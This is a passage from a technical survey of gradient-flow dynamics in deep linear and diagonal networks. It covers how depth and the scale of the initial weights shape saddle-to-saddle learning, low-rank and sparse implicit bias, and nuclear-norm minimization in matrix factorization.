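$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\begin{pmatrix}4&2.1\\2.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

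A one-layer model would change all four entries at the same speed. When training starts near zero, $W$ is also the total movement so far, so Arora, Cohen and Hazan describe depth as speeding up movement in directions training has already taken. They compare the effect to momentum.

No penalty added to the loss can reproduce this motion. For networks with one output and more than two layers, Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved that the right-hand side is not the gradient of any function of $W$, if $G$ is continuous near $W=0$ and nonzero there. This result is about the path, so it does not contradict the theorems showing that deep classifiers end at minimizers of a norm.

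They also tested the equation on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor measurements. Real two- and three-layer networks closely followed its predictions, and changing the hidden width from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. When each model used its best step size, depth slightly slowed training on the squared error but greatly sped it up on the fourth power of the error.

### Why large singular values grow faster

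Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extracted an equation for each singular value. Write $\sigma_r=u_r^\top Wv_r$, where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the corresponding unit singular vectors. A unit vector can change only at right angles to itself, so rotations of $u_r$ and $v_r$ do not affect $\sigma_r$ to first order, and $d\sigma_r/dt=u_r^\top(dW/dt)v_r$. Inserting the end-to-end equation gives $L$ equal terms:

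$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\,g_r,\qquad g_r=-u_r^\top Gv_r .$$

Here $g_r$ is the rate at which the loss would fall as $\sigma_r$ grew. In a one-layer model, $\sigma_r$ changes at rate $g_r$. In a deep network, each layer's gradient contains the other $L-1$ layers, which scale it by $\sigma_r^{(L-1)/L}$. Those layers also scale the effect of that layer's update on the output by the same amount, for a combined factor of $\sigma_r^{2-2/L}$. All $L$ layers contribute equally, which multiplies the total rate by $L$.

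The factor $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$ therefore slows the growth of small singular values and speeds up the growth of large ones. At $\sigma=0.001$, it is 0.002 for two layers and 0.0003 for three. At $\sigma=4$, it is 8 for two layers and about 19 for three.

Arora, Hu and colleagues compared two singular values whose $g_r$ stay in a fixed ratio. Suppose both start at 0.001 and the weaker one's $g_r$ is always a quarter of the stronger one's. When the stronger one reaches 2, the weaker one is at about 0.5 with one layer, 0.0067 with two and 0.0022 with three. With three layers, the weaker one stays below 0.0024 however large the stronger one becomes. Depth therefore widens gaps between singular values, which favors matrices of approximately low rank.

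The singular vectors usually change too. Arora, Hu and colleagues showed that, when the singular values are distinct and nonzero, the singular vectors stay constant only if they align with those of $G$.

### Learning one component at a time

Take two layers and the loss $\ell(W)=\tfrac12\|W-M\|_F^2$, where $M$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Squared error has this form, up to a constant, when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Start both layers at $\sqrt{0.001}$ times the identity, so that both singular values of $W$ are 0.001 and all singular vectors are already aligned with those of $M$. Then $g_r=s-\sigma$, where $s$ is the target, and each singular value follows its own equation:

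$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{0.001}-1\right)e^{-2st}} .$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its target at

$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\log\left(\frac{s}{0.001}-1\right),$$

which is about 1.04 for the target 4 and 3.45 for the target 1. In a one-layer model, $d\sigma/dt=s-\sigma$, and both singular values reach half their targets at $t\approx0.69$.

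| $t$ | two layers, target 4 | two layers, target 1 | one layer, target 4 | one layer, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 1.57 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 3.46 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 0.99 |

At $t=2$, the two-layer network has learned the larger component almost perfectly and the smaller one hardly at all, so its end-to-end matrix is close to rank one. The one-layer model has learned the same fraction of both components at every point in training. If training runs to convergence, however, both models reach the same matrix, because this loss has only one minimizer. The order of learning affects the final solution only when training stops early or when several matrices fit the data.

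Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found this solution and gave the equation for deeper networks, $d\sigma/dt=L\sigma^{2-2/L}(s-\sigma)$. In their setting, each $s$ measures the strength of one association between inputs and outputs, and the network learns the strongest associations first. With three layers and the same starting value of 0.001, the times to reach half of each target in the example increase to 2.37 and 9.14.

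Smaller starting values delay each component's rise but don't slow it down. With two layers and a start of $10^{-6}$, the larger component reaches half its target at time 1.90 and the smaller one at 6.91. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target still takes about 0.55 for the larger component and 2.2 for the smaller one.

Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved similar results for gradient descent with finite steps, at any depth and for symmetric targets. All layers start at the same small multiple of the identity and remain equal, so finite steps do not disturb the balance. In the example, their bound guarantees convergence for any step size below 0.0625. They also simulated a two-layer factorization of a $200\times200$ target with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, and tracked its effective rank, defined as the nuclear norm divided by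 the largest singular value. The effective rank first dropped to about 1, then rose through plateaus matching 1, 1.5 and 1.6, the effective ranks of the target's best approximations of rank one, two and three.

### From saddle point to saddle point

The plateaus correspond to saddle points. In the example, the loss starts near 8.5, its value at $W=0$. After the network has learned the larger component, the loss stays for a while near 0.5, its value at the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0. As in the diagonal network that started at $a=b=(1,0)$, a component that is zero in both layers stays at zero, but a small value in both makes it grow. The matrix with entries 0 and 1 is also a saddle point, but training bypasses it because the larger component grows faster.

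Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether this picture holds for small random weights, with no alignment or balance. They considered any twice-differentiable convex loss $\ell$ that the zero matrix does not minimize. Near the origin, $G$ is approximately the constant matrix $-M$, where $M=-\nabla\ell(0)$. For two layers,

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}\approx W_2^\top M,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}\approx MW_1^\top .$$

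Let $s$ be a singular value of $M$, with input direction $v$ and output direction $u$, and define $p=W_1v$ and $q=W_2^\top u$. These satisfy $dp/dt\approx sq$ and $dq/dt\approx sp$, so $p+q$ grows like $e^{st}$ while $p-q$ shrinks like $e^{-st}$. The two layers therefore come to match along every direction, and the direction with the largest $s$ outgrows all others. If the singular values are 4 and 1, the stronger direction grows a hundredfold in the time the weaker one grows about threefold. If the starting weights are small enough, this happens before $W$ is large enough to change $G$. This explains why, in simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks with small random weights closely followed the formula for aligned ones.

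Jacot and colleagues proved that the first stage occurs. As the size of the random starting weights goes to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along the path of a network with one neuron per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. The path leads to a point where every layer has rank one. The theorem requires the largest singular value of $\nabla\ell(0)$ to be unique. The result holds with probability 1 for up to three layers. For deeper networks, they proved only that it holds with probability at least 1/2, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at connected saddle points.

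They conjectured that training then continues through saddle points of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. In effect, it would look for a good rank-one solution, then a rank-two solution, and so on. In one experiment, a four-layer network completing a partly observed rank-3 matrix passed through three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. Two obstacles kept them from a proof:

- Training might approach the second saddle point from an exceptional direction and fail to leave it by the fastest route. At the origin, the random start makes this unlikely. Adding a little noise near each saddle point could solve the problem.
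- With more than two layers, the loss has a different shape near later saddle points. At the origin, all derivatives below order $L$ vanish, whereas a rank-one saddle point has nonzero second derivatives in some directions.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026) write in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that Berthier (2023) and Pesme and Flammarion (2023) described the whole sequence for diagonal linear networks.

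The time needed to leave the origin depends strongly on depth. Jacot and colleagues found that, for starting weights of size $\alpha$, this time grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ with two layers and like $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ with $L > 2$ layers. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the time with two layers, but multiplies it by about 10 with three layers and 100 with four. In earlier experiments by Arora, Cohen and Hazan, a four-layer network that started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer network appeared stuck even after 100,000. Both began improving immediately when their layers started at the identity, which is balanced but far from the saddle point at the origin.

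Width also matters if the starting weights shrink too slowly as the network widens. Jacot and colleagues drew the starting weights with variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the width. As $w$ increases, the starting point approaches a global minimum if $\gamma<1$ and a saddle point if $\gamma>1$. When $\gamma<1$, the network trains in the lazy regime, without plateaus.

### Unbalanced starts

Balance is necessary for the slow start and the clear stages. Consider a single component of a two-layer network, with weight $a$ in the second layer, weight $b$ in the first, $\sigma=ab$ and target $s$. Gradient flow gives $d\sigma/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-\sigma)$. The conservation law fixes $\delta=a^2-b^2$, and $(a^2+b^2)^2=\delta^2+4a^2b^2$, so

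$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sqrt{\delta^2+4\sigma^2}\;(s-\sigma).$$

This is the balanced equation when $\delta=0$. For any other $\delta$, the speed is nonzero at $\sigma=0$. Suppose the second layer in the example starts at the identity and the first at 0.001 times the identity. The initial end-to-end matrix is the same as before, but $\delta\approx1$, and the times to reach half the target drop from 1.04 and 3.45 to 0.33 and 0.60. If the second layer instead starts at 10 times the identity and the first at 0.0001 times the identity, $\delta\approx100$. The network behaves almost exactly like a one-layer model trained 100 times as fast, and the second layer's weights change by less than 0.1%.

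Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a richer version of this model exactly. Their network has one hidden neuron and computes $a\,w^\top x$, where $a$ is a number and $w$ a vector that has to turn toward the target direction. If both layers use the same learning rate, the conserved quantity is $\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2$. The direction of imbalance matters here:

- If $a$ is much larger than $w$, the small vector $w$ turns and grows quickly, while $a$ barely changes. This is lazy training.
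- If $w$ is much larger than $a$, then $a$ quickly adjusts to the best value for the current direction. The long vector $w$ turns only slowly, at a rate proportional to $1/|\delta|$.

Kunin and colleagues concluded that linear networks learn features quickly only from balanced initializations. This feature learning happens in the rich regime, where the weights move far from their initial values and the network does not behave like its linearization.

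Perfectly balanced weights can also keep gradient descent from reaching the target. If $a=b$ at the start and the target is $-1$, the conservation law prevents the weights from taking opposite signs, so their product falls to zero and stays there, at the saddle point. Chou and colleagues proved the matrix version, in which gradient descent from identical layers recovers only the positive eigenvalues of the target. When the first layer started slightly smaller than the others, gradient descent also recovered the negative eigenvalues, after an additional delay.

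### Nonlinear networks

The conservation law for the layers' norms also holds exactly for ReLU networks, but not for most smooth activations. Rawal and DeWeese showed that an activation $\phi$ changes the difference $\|W_{j+1}\|_F^2-\|W_j\|_F^2$ at a rate that depends on $z\phi'(z)-\phi(z)$. For tanh, this expression is about $-\tfrac23z^3$ near zero, so the law is nearly exact while the signals in the network are small.

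This gives the first escape time for smooth networks with one output, trained by gradient flow on squared error. If $r$ early layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at scale 1, the time is constant in $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. These are the rates for linear networks, with $r$ replacing the total depth. The result requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs.

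They also found that several features of the target emerge together during this escape, in fixed proportions. This fits the linear theory. With one output, the end-to-end matrix is a single row, so it has only one singular value and no separate components to learn one after another.

In deep ReLU networks, the first escape from a saddle point only partly resembles the linear case. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that along the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least like $\ell^{1/4}$. Later layers are therefore close to rank one, but early layers need not be. In one of their examples, the first layer has rank two. Their description of the subsequent saddle points is a conjecture.

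Unbalanced initial weights can have the opposite effect in nonlinear networks. Kunin and colleagues trained wide two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a smaller one. When the initial weights were small overall, making them larger in the second layer than in the first aligned the neurons with those of the smaller network and gave the lowest test loss. Making the first layer's weights larger did not align them. In a ReLU network, unlike a linear one, changing the direction of a neuron's input weights changes which inputs activate it, so rapid changes in the first layer can create new features.

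## How the size of the initial weights changes the solution

In deep linear networks, smaller initial weights delay learning and separate it into stages. When several solutions fit the data exactly, the size of the initial weights can also determine which one training reaches. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) derived this dependence exactly for diagonal linear networks trained on squared error.

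Their model writes each coefficient of a linear model as a difference of squares,

$$w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2,$$

and starts every $u_i$ and $v_i$ at the same value $\alpha>0$. Because $u_i^2-v_i^2=(u_i+v_i)(u_i-v_i)$, this is a two-layer diagonal network with one layer starting at $2\alpha$ and the other at zero. The model outputs zero at the start, whatever $\alpha$ is, and its coefficients can take either sign. An attention head with diagonal key and query matrices contains products of the same kind.

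### The function that gradient flow minimizes

Let the loss be $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$, and let $g=X^\top(Xw-y)$ be its gradient with respect to $w$. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the weights is

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-2u_ig_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=2v_ig_i .$$

Write $G_i(t)=-\int_0^tg_i$ for the accumulated negative gradient. The solutions are $u_i=\alpha e^{2G_i}$ and $v_i=\alpha e^{-2G_i}$, so

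$$w_i=\alpha^2\left(e^{4G_i}-e^{-4G_i}\right)=2\alpha^2\sinh(4G_i).$$

Every gradient $g$ is a combination of the rows of $X$, and so is $G$. If training converges to an exact solution $\hat w$, there is therefore a vector $\nu$ with

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{\hat w_i}{2\alpha^2}=(X^\top\nu)_i\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

The left-hand side is the derivative, at $\hat w_i$, of one term of the function

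$$Q_\alpha(w)=\sum_i\left[w_i\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}-\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}+2\alpha^2\right].$$

This function is strictly convex. Any other exact solution is $\hat w+z$ with $Xz=0$, and convexity gives

$$Q_\alpha(\hat w+z)>Q_\alpha(\hat w)+\nabla Q_\alpha(\hat w)^\top z=Q_\alpha(\hat w)+\nu^\top Xz=Q_\alpha(\hat w).$$

Gradient flow therefore ends at the exact solution with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. For ordinary linear regression, the same argument with $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ in place of $Q_\alpha$ gives the minimum-norm solution.

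The two limits follow from the shape of the arcsinh function. When $\alpha$ is large, $w_i/2\alpha^2$ is small and arcsinh is nearly linear, so

$$Q_\alpha(w)\approx\frac{1}{4\alpha^2}\sum_iw_i^2 ,$$

and training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. When $\alpha$ is small, arcsinh behaves like a logarithm, and

$$Q_\alpha(w)\approx\log\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,\sum_i|w_i|+\sum_i|w_i|\left(\log|w_i|-1\right).$$

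As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the first sum dominates, and the solution approaches the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

For the single equation $w_1+2w_2=5$, the condition on $\hat w$ reads $w_1=2\alpha^2\sinh\nu$ and $w_2=2\alpha^2\sinh2\nu$. Eliminating $\nu$ leaves one equation for $w_1$:

$$w_1\left(1+4\sqrt{1+\frac{w_1^2}{4\alpha^4}}\right)=5 .$$

| $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | final $u_2$ divided by initial $u_2$ |
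|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 2.003 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 2.171 | 2.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 | 15.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 158 |

The solution moves from $(1,2)$ toward the sparse solution $(0,2.5)$, with most of the change between $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow does not find the exact fit whose weights $(u,v)$ are nearest to their starting point, although it does in linear regression. Minimizing that distance gives the same two limits but a different function in between, and that function approaches the $\ell_1$ norm much faster as $\alpha$ shrinks.

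### Lazy and rich training

The last column of the table shows the difference between the lazy and rich regimes. At $\alpha=10$, the weights change by about half a percent, and the model's linearization around its initial weights predicts the final $w_2$ almost perfectly. At $\alpha=0.01$, $u_2$ grows 158-fold, and the linearization predicts a final $w_2$ of 0.03, while the actual value is 2.49.

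The speed of each coefficient explains why the regimes lead to different solutions. The product $u_iv_i$ stays equal to $\alpha^2$ throughout training, so $u_i^2+v_i^2=\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}$ and

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-4\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}\;g_i .$$

For large $\alpha$, the square root is nearly the constant $2\alpha^2$, so the coefficients follow ordinary gradient flow at a higher speed. For small $\alpha$, the square root is close to $|w_i|$ once a coefficient has started to grow, so large coefficients grow faster than small ones. The same mechanism separates singular values in deep linear networks.

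The regime can greatly affect accuracy on new data. Suppose only $r$ of the $d$ true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are random Gaussian. The $\ell_1$ solution then needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to predict well, whereas the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of $d$.

Woodworth and colleagues also looked for the effect in a nonlinear network, a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They multiplied a standard random initialization by different factors, and every resulting network fit the training set perfectly. The test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer. The standard initialization (factor 1) was just outside the lazy regime. They trained with a cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent, so the formula for $Q_\alpha$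 does not apply, but the dependence on scale is similar.

In classification, the initial scale does not affect the limit, but it can still decide the result of a real training run. Vardi describes a result for diagonal networks trained only until the loss reaches a fixed value such as $10^{-10}$. If the initial weights are large relative to that accuracy, the bias is toward a small Euclidean norm. An example is a single signed point $(1,2)$ with the exponential loss. The formula $w_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(4G_i)$ applies here because it holds for any loss that depends only on $Xw$. As the loss goes to zero, $w_2/w_1$ goes to infinity for every $\alpha$. When the loss reaches $10^{-10}$, however, the ratio is 3.5 for $\alpha=1$ but only 2.0005 for $\alpha=10$. With $\alpha=10$, the ratio would not reach 3.5 until the loss fell to about $10^{-1000}$.

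### How small the initial weights must be

At depth two, the small-$\alpha$ approximation weights the $\ell_1$ norm more heavily than the second sum by a factor of only $\log(1/\alpha^2)$. This factor grows slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks, from 9.2 at $\alpha=0.01$ to 27.6 at $\alpha=10^{-6}$. The second sum favors spreading the coefficients out, and it can outweigh small differences in $\ell_1$ norm until $\alpha$ is tiny.

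Woodworth and colleagues proved that an exponentially small $\alpha$ is enough to bring the $\ell_1$ norm within a chosen factor of its minimum. For some problems, this is much smaller than necessary. In the example, their condition for getting within 10% of the minimum requires $\alpha\approx2\times10^{-8}$, but 0.35 is small enough.

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found the exact rate at which the trained solution approaches the $\ell_1$ solution as the size of the initial weights, $\alpha$, shrinks, assuming the $\ell_1$ solution is unique. The rate depends on a number $\varrho$ between 0 and 1, which differs between problems. When the coefficients move away from the $\ell_1$ solution but still fit the data, those that were zero add to the $\ell_1$ norm, while the others may reduce it. The largest possible ratio of this reduction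 to the addition is $\varrho$. At depth two, the distance to the $\ell_1$ solution shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^{2(1-\varrho)}$.

The equation $w_1+cw_2=5$ with $c>1$ has $\varrho=1/c$. With $c=2$, the distance is proportional to $\alpha$, which matches the table. With $c=1.1$, it is proportional to $\alpha^{0.18}$, so it shrinks much more slowly as $\alpha$ decreases. The $\ell_1$ solution is then about $(0,4.55)$, but $\alpha=0.01$ gives $(1.30,3.36)$.

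A third layer changes this rate. With $w_i=u_i^3-v_i^3$, the same steps as before give

$$w_i=\alpha^3\left[(1-z_i)^{-3}-(1+z_i)^{-3}\right],\qquad z=X^\top\nu,$$

where every $z_i$ stays between $-1$ and 1. For $w_1+cw_2=5$, $z_1$ is always $z_2/c$. The second coefficient can become arbitrarily large as $z_2$ approaches 1, but by then $z_1$ has reached only $1/c$, so $w_1$ is still a fixed multiple of $\alpha^3$. At depth two, by contrast, both coefficients grow exponentially, and the weaker one keeps growing as long as the stronger one does.

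The next table gives the $\alpha$ at which $w_1$ falls to 1% of the value of $w_2$ in the $\ell_1$ solution.

| equation | depth 2 | depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1+2w_2=5$ | 0.016 | 0.17 |
| $w_1+1.1w_2=5$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ | 0.04 |

For any depth $L\ge3$, Matt and Stöger proved that the distance shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^L$, whatever $\varrho$ is, although the constant grows as $\varrho$ approaches 1. They also simulated the recovery of 300 coefficients, five of them nonzero, from 60 measurements, computing the predicted endpoints directly instead of training the layers. Without noise, the solutions approached the $\ell_1$ solution quickly at every depth. Noise made $\varrho$ close to 1, and at a noise level of 3%, the two-layer solution was still less accurate than the $\ell_1$ solution when $\alpha^2$ was $10^{-7}$. Deeper networks matched the $\ell_1$ solution's accuracy with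 larger initial weights.

Depth speeds up the approach to the $\ell_1$ solution but does not change the limit. In classification, however, the penalty of a diagonal network, $\sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}$, depends on its depth $L$. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights to a regression loss would also produce this penalty. Woodworth and colleagues called the difference surprising.

Small initial weights also slow training, because the origin is a saddle point. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest $\alpha$ that still generalizes well. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues, 2024) reports that six-layer diagonal networks converged faster from larger initial weights.

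### The path from a vanishing start

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, gradient flow spends almost all its time near saddle points and jumps between them comparatively quickly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) gives an algorithm that computes every saddle point and jump time for two-layer networks. At each saddle point, some coefficients are zero and the others minimize the loss with those zeros held fixed.

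The algorithm follows from $u_i=\alpha e^{2G_i}$. This weight stays negligible until $G_i$ reaches about $\tfrac12\log(1/\alpha)$, and $v_i$ stays negligible until $G_i$ reaches the negative of that value. Divide $G_i$ by $\tfrac12\log(1/\alpha)$ to get a running total $s_i$, and measure time in the same unit. Then:

1. While the coefficients rest at a saddle point, each $s_i$ changes at the constant rate $-g_i$.
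2. When some $s_i$ of a zero coefficient reaches 1 or $-1$, that coefficient can become positive or negative, respectively.
3. The coefficients jump to the point with the lowest loss among those allowed by the current totals. A coefficient with $s_i=1$ may be positive or zero, one with $s_i=-1$ may be negative or zero, and all others must be zero.

For $w_1+2w_2=5$, the path has a single jump. At the origin, $s_1$ and $s_2$ grow at rates 5 and 10, so $s_2$ reaches 1 first and $w$ jumps to $(0,2.5)$, where the loss is zero.

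Pesme and Flammarion illustrate a more complicated path with two coefficients and a loss whose only minimum is $w^*=(-0.2,2)$. Their saddle points correspond to

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the loss $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$, the algorithm gives the following jumps.

| time | totals $(s_1,s_2)$ | $w$ after the jump | loss after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,0)$ | start at $(0,0)$ | 0.14 |
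| 5 | $(1,0.8)$ | $(0.2,0)$ | 0.12 |
| 6.67 | $(1,1)$ | $(0,1.6)$ | 0.012 |
| 23.33 | $(-1,1)$ | $(-0.2,2)$ | 0 |

The first coefficient grows with the wrong sign, returns to near zero and later grows with the right sign. It cannot change sign at the second jump because, while $u_1$ was of order 1, $v_1=\alpha^2/u_1$ was of order $\alpha^2$, far below its starting value. The total $s_1$ must fall from 1 to $-1$ before $v_1$ is large enough to affect the coefficient, and this fall takes up most of the training time.

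Pesme and Flammarion proved that for almost all datasets the algorithm stops after finitely many jumps, lowers the loss at each one and ends at the minimum $\ell_1$-norm solution. If the input features are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients are sparse and differ enough in size, the coefficients become nonzero one at a time, from largest to smallest, and none returns to zero. The theorem does not give the rate at which actual trajectories approach this path as $\alpha$ shrinks, and in their experiments the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle point.

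The next saddle point that gradient flow visits depends on the totals $s_i$, and thus on the whole history of training. The result therefore also corrects a simple greedy picture of saddle-to-saddle training, in which gradient flow leaves each saddle point in the direction where the loss curves downward most steeply. In diagonal networks, that greedy rule would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, a sparse-regression algorithm that does not always find the minimum $\ell_1$ solution. After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that the algorithm gradient flow does follow had already been proposed, for other reasons, by researchers in compressed sensing, the study of sparse recovery from few measurements.

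### Uneven starts and deeper networks

So far, all weights have started at the same $\alpha$. At depth two, if the initial weights differ by fixed ratios, the large-$\alpha$ limit becomes a weighted Euclidean norm, but the small-$\alpha$ limit doesn't change. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) showed that if some weights shrink faster than others, the small-$\alpha$ limit becomes a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, whose minimizer can be far from the ordinary $\ell_1$ solution. In the example, let the first coordinate start at $s$ and the second at $s^3$. As $s$ goes to zero, their weights in the norm have the ratio 1 to 3. With weights 1 and 3, the norm is 5 at $(5,0)$ and 7.5 at $(0,2.5)$, so training ends near $(5,0)$.

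Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the path and its endpoint to networks with three or more layers and general initial weights. They multiply a fixed set of starting weights by $s$ and let $s$ go to zero. Each coefficient has a threshold $t_i^+$ for becoming positive and $t_i^-$ for becoming negative, in place of the common threshold of 1. The coefficient whose running total first reaches its threshold switches on, and training ends at the exact solution that minimizes

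$$\sum_i\left(t_i^+\max(w_i,0)+t_i^-\max(-w_i,0)\right).$$

With three or more layers, the thresholds depend on the ratios of the initial weights, even in the limit. If the three weights for coefficient $i$ all start near $c_is$, then $t_i^+$ is about $1/c_i$. For $w_1+2w_2=5$, starting the first coordinate's weights three times as large as the second's gives $(5,0)$ a lower penalty than $(0,2.5)$. With two layers, the same change has no effect in the limit. Depth makes it easier to reach a sparse solution, but it also makes the choice of nonzero coefficients more sensitive to the initial weights.

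The theorem also covers two-layer models in which each coefficient is a more general function of its own weights, provided the function's only critical point is a saddle at zero. The thresholds are then inversely proportional to the function's strongest upward and downward curvature at zero. In an example with four features, Zhao and colleagues showed that halving the penalty on the first coefficient changes the selected features from the third and fourth to the first and fourth. They tested the predicted path by running gradient descent from an initial scale of $10^{-60}$ in high-precision arithmetic, and observed the three predicted stages. For practical initial scales and more than two layers, the exact formula is still limited to special initializations, such as equal weights. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended it from gradient flow to gradient descent, where the finite steps have the same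 effect as changing the initial weights.

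## Whether matrix factorization prefers low norm or low rank

From small initial weights, a diagonal linear network ends near the exact solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. The nuclear norm is the $\ell_1$ norm of the singular values, so it is the natural analogue for a network of full matrices. Such a network ends at the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm in some cases, but in others gradient flow approaches a matrix of lower rank with a much larger norm.

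### Recovering a matrix from partial data

Matrix completion means filling in a matrix $W^*$ from some of its entries, such as a table of film ratings in which each user has rated only a few films. Matrix sensing is more general. Each measurement is a weighted sum of entries,

$$y_i=\langle A_i,W^*\rangle ,$$

where $\langle A,W\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. The data usually leave many matrices possible, but low rank narrows the choice. A $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5 has only 975 degrees of freedom, compared with 10,000 for an unrestricted one. A classical method picks the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit. This is a convex problem, and with enough suitable measurements its solution is exactly $W^*$.

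Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied gradient descent without any such rule. They wrote $W=UU^\top$ with a square $U$, which can produce every positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues) and so does not limit the rank. In one experiment, they tried to recover $50\times50$ matrices of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent on $U$ recovered them well if it started near zero and took small steps, but gradient descent on $W$ itself did not.

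The solutions also had nuclear norms close to the minimum, which led to a conjecture about gradient flow started at $W(0)=\alpha W_0$, where $W_0$ is any full-rank matrix. The conjecture is that if the endpoint converges as $\alpha\to0$ and the limit fits the data, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data.

To look for counterexamples, Gunasekar and colleagues tried nearly every type of $3\times3$ completion problem with four known entries. They tested 10,000 sets of values for each of 15 patterns of known entries, discarding problems with no positive semidefinite solution. When gradient descent started from a small initialization, numerical error could explain every deviation from the minimum norm.

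The result was less clear in a larger test, which used a table of ratings by 943 users for 1,682 films. Gradient descent reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, while the minimum was 8,391, but its test error was lower than that of the minimum-norm solution (0.263 against 0.288). Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that such gaps in norm might mean the conjecture needed weakening, but the gaps could also come from numerical error or from starting too far from zero.

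### The case they proved

Let $r_i=\langle A_i,W\rangle-y_i$ be the error on measurement $i$, and let $G=\sum_ir_iA_i$. With a suitable unit of time, gradient flow on $U$ gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-(GW+WG).$$

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starts at $W(0)=\alpha I$ when the matrices $A_i$ commute, meaning that the order in which one multiplies them does not matter. The equation then has the solution

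$$W(t)=\alpha\,e^{2S(t)},\qquad S(t)=-\int_0^tG .$$

All these matrices share the same eigenvectors. If $s_k$ is an eigenvalue of $S$ at the end of training, the corresponding eigenvalue of $W$ is

$$\sigma_k=\alpha e^{2s_k}=e^{(n_k-1)\log(1/\alpha)},\qquad n_k=\frac{2s_k}{\log(1/\alpha)} .$$

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, $n_k$ must approach 1 wherever $\sigma_k$ stays positive. It cannot stay above 1 anywhere, because $\sigma_k$ would then go to infinity. Let $N$ be the matrix with eigenvalues $n_k$. It is a combination of the $A_i$, so $\langle N,W'\rangle$ has the same value for every $W'$ that fits the data. For the limit $\hat W$ and any other positive semidefinite solution $W'$,

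$$\operatorname{tr}\hat W=\langle N,\hat W\rangle=\langle N,W'\rangle\le\operatorname{tr}W' ,$$

up to errors that vanish with $\alpha$. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the nuclear norm for positive semidefinite matrices, so $\hat W$ has the smallest nuclear norm.

When the $A_i$ do not commute, the exponential formula fails because the result depends on the order in which the errors act. The $A_i$ already fail to commute when the data include one diagonal and one off-diagonal entry of a symmetric $2\times2$ matrix.

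Arora and colleagues extended the theorem for commuting measurements to any number of layers, all starting at the same small multiple of the identity. According to this theory, depth should not change the solution, but in their experiments it did.
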